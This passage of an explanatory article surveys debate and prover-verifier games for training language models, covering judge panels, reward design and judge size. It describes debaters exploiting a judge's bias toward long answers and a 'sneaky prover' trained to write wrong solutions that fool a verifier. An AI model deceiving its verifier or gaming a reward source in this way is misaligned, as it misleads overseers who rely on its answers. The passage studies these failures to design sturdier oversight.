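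None of these judges was used to reward debaters, but the results suggest how a developer might choose judges for that purpose. Kenton and colleagues ran one judge eight times on each debate, which averages out its random errors but not its biases. A debater that exploits the judge's preference for long answers can win all eight votes. With a panel of three different judges, a trick that works on only one wins a third of the votes, and earns nothing if the reward depends entirely on the majority verdict. This protection is only partial, because judges from different companies still share many errors.

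### A mixture of opposed and shared rewards

Prover-verifier games combine the two kinds of reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in two roles, and trained a small model, the verifier, to judge the solutions.

| Role | What earns the most reward |
|---|---|
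| Helpful prover | A right solution that convinces the verifier |
| Sneaky prover | A wrong solution that convinces the verifier |
| Verifier | Scores that separate right solutions from wrong ones |

The helpful prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier recognizes a right solution, while the sneaky prover gains only when the verifier makes a mistake. An answer key determines who has succeeded. The helpful prover's reward therefore depends on being right and understandable, not on defeating anyone.

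In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions by the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, then trained the provers to convince it. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. People given 45 seconds to check the helpful prover's solutions judged them more accurately as the rounds went on. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less accurately.

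Kirchner and colleagues also tried removing the two roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. With many of the verifiers, accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on true answers generally delayed this drop in later rounds, but in a small pilot study, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to give right answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss of accuracy. They trained one model to solve the problems, then another to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, without changing the answers. Accuracy was 57.0% before the rewriting and 56.9% after it, while a model that had to solve and explain at the same time reached only 22.3%. They used older,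 small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The same division could help a panel. One member could be trained with a reward for finding the right answer and another with a reward for explaining it, so that neither has to give up accuracy to persuade.

### Should the judge learn too?

If the judge never changes, the debaters are trained against a fixed source of reward. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training against any such source will uncover its flaws, unless something in the training process prevents this. Updating the judge could remove some of those flaws, but the judge then needs a reward as well.

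The judge's reward has to come from outside the debate. If the judge shared the generator's reward for winning, it would do best to accept every solution, and if it shared the critic's, it would do best to reject every one. Rewarding the judge for agreeing with both debaters would be no better, because all three could settle on whatever answer was easiest to agree on.

When there is an answer key, the obvious choice is to reward the judge for its own accuracy, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. Irving and colleagues warn that training the judge jointly with the debaters is a particularly bad test of debate, because it assumes we know the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. In their digit experiment, they trained the judge first and then kept it fixed. For questions without a key, they suggest training a model to predict how people would judge a debate and checking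 its predictions by showing people the same debates.

The judge's size may also matter. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training worked similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of such a similar model. This is a reason not to use copies of one model as both debaters and judge.

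A judge's errors can also multiply. Lechner and colleagues proved that on some problems, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best methods make roughly *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A developer with only a few known answers therefore has good reason to use some of them to test and correct the judge before using its verdicts as rewards.
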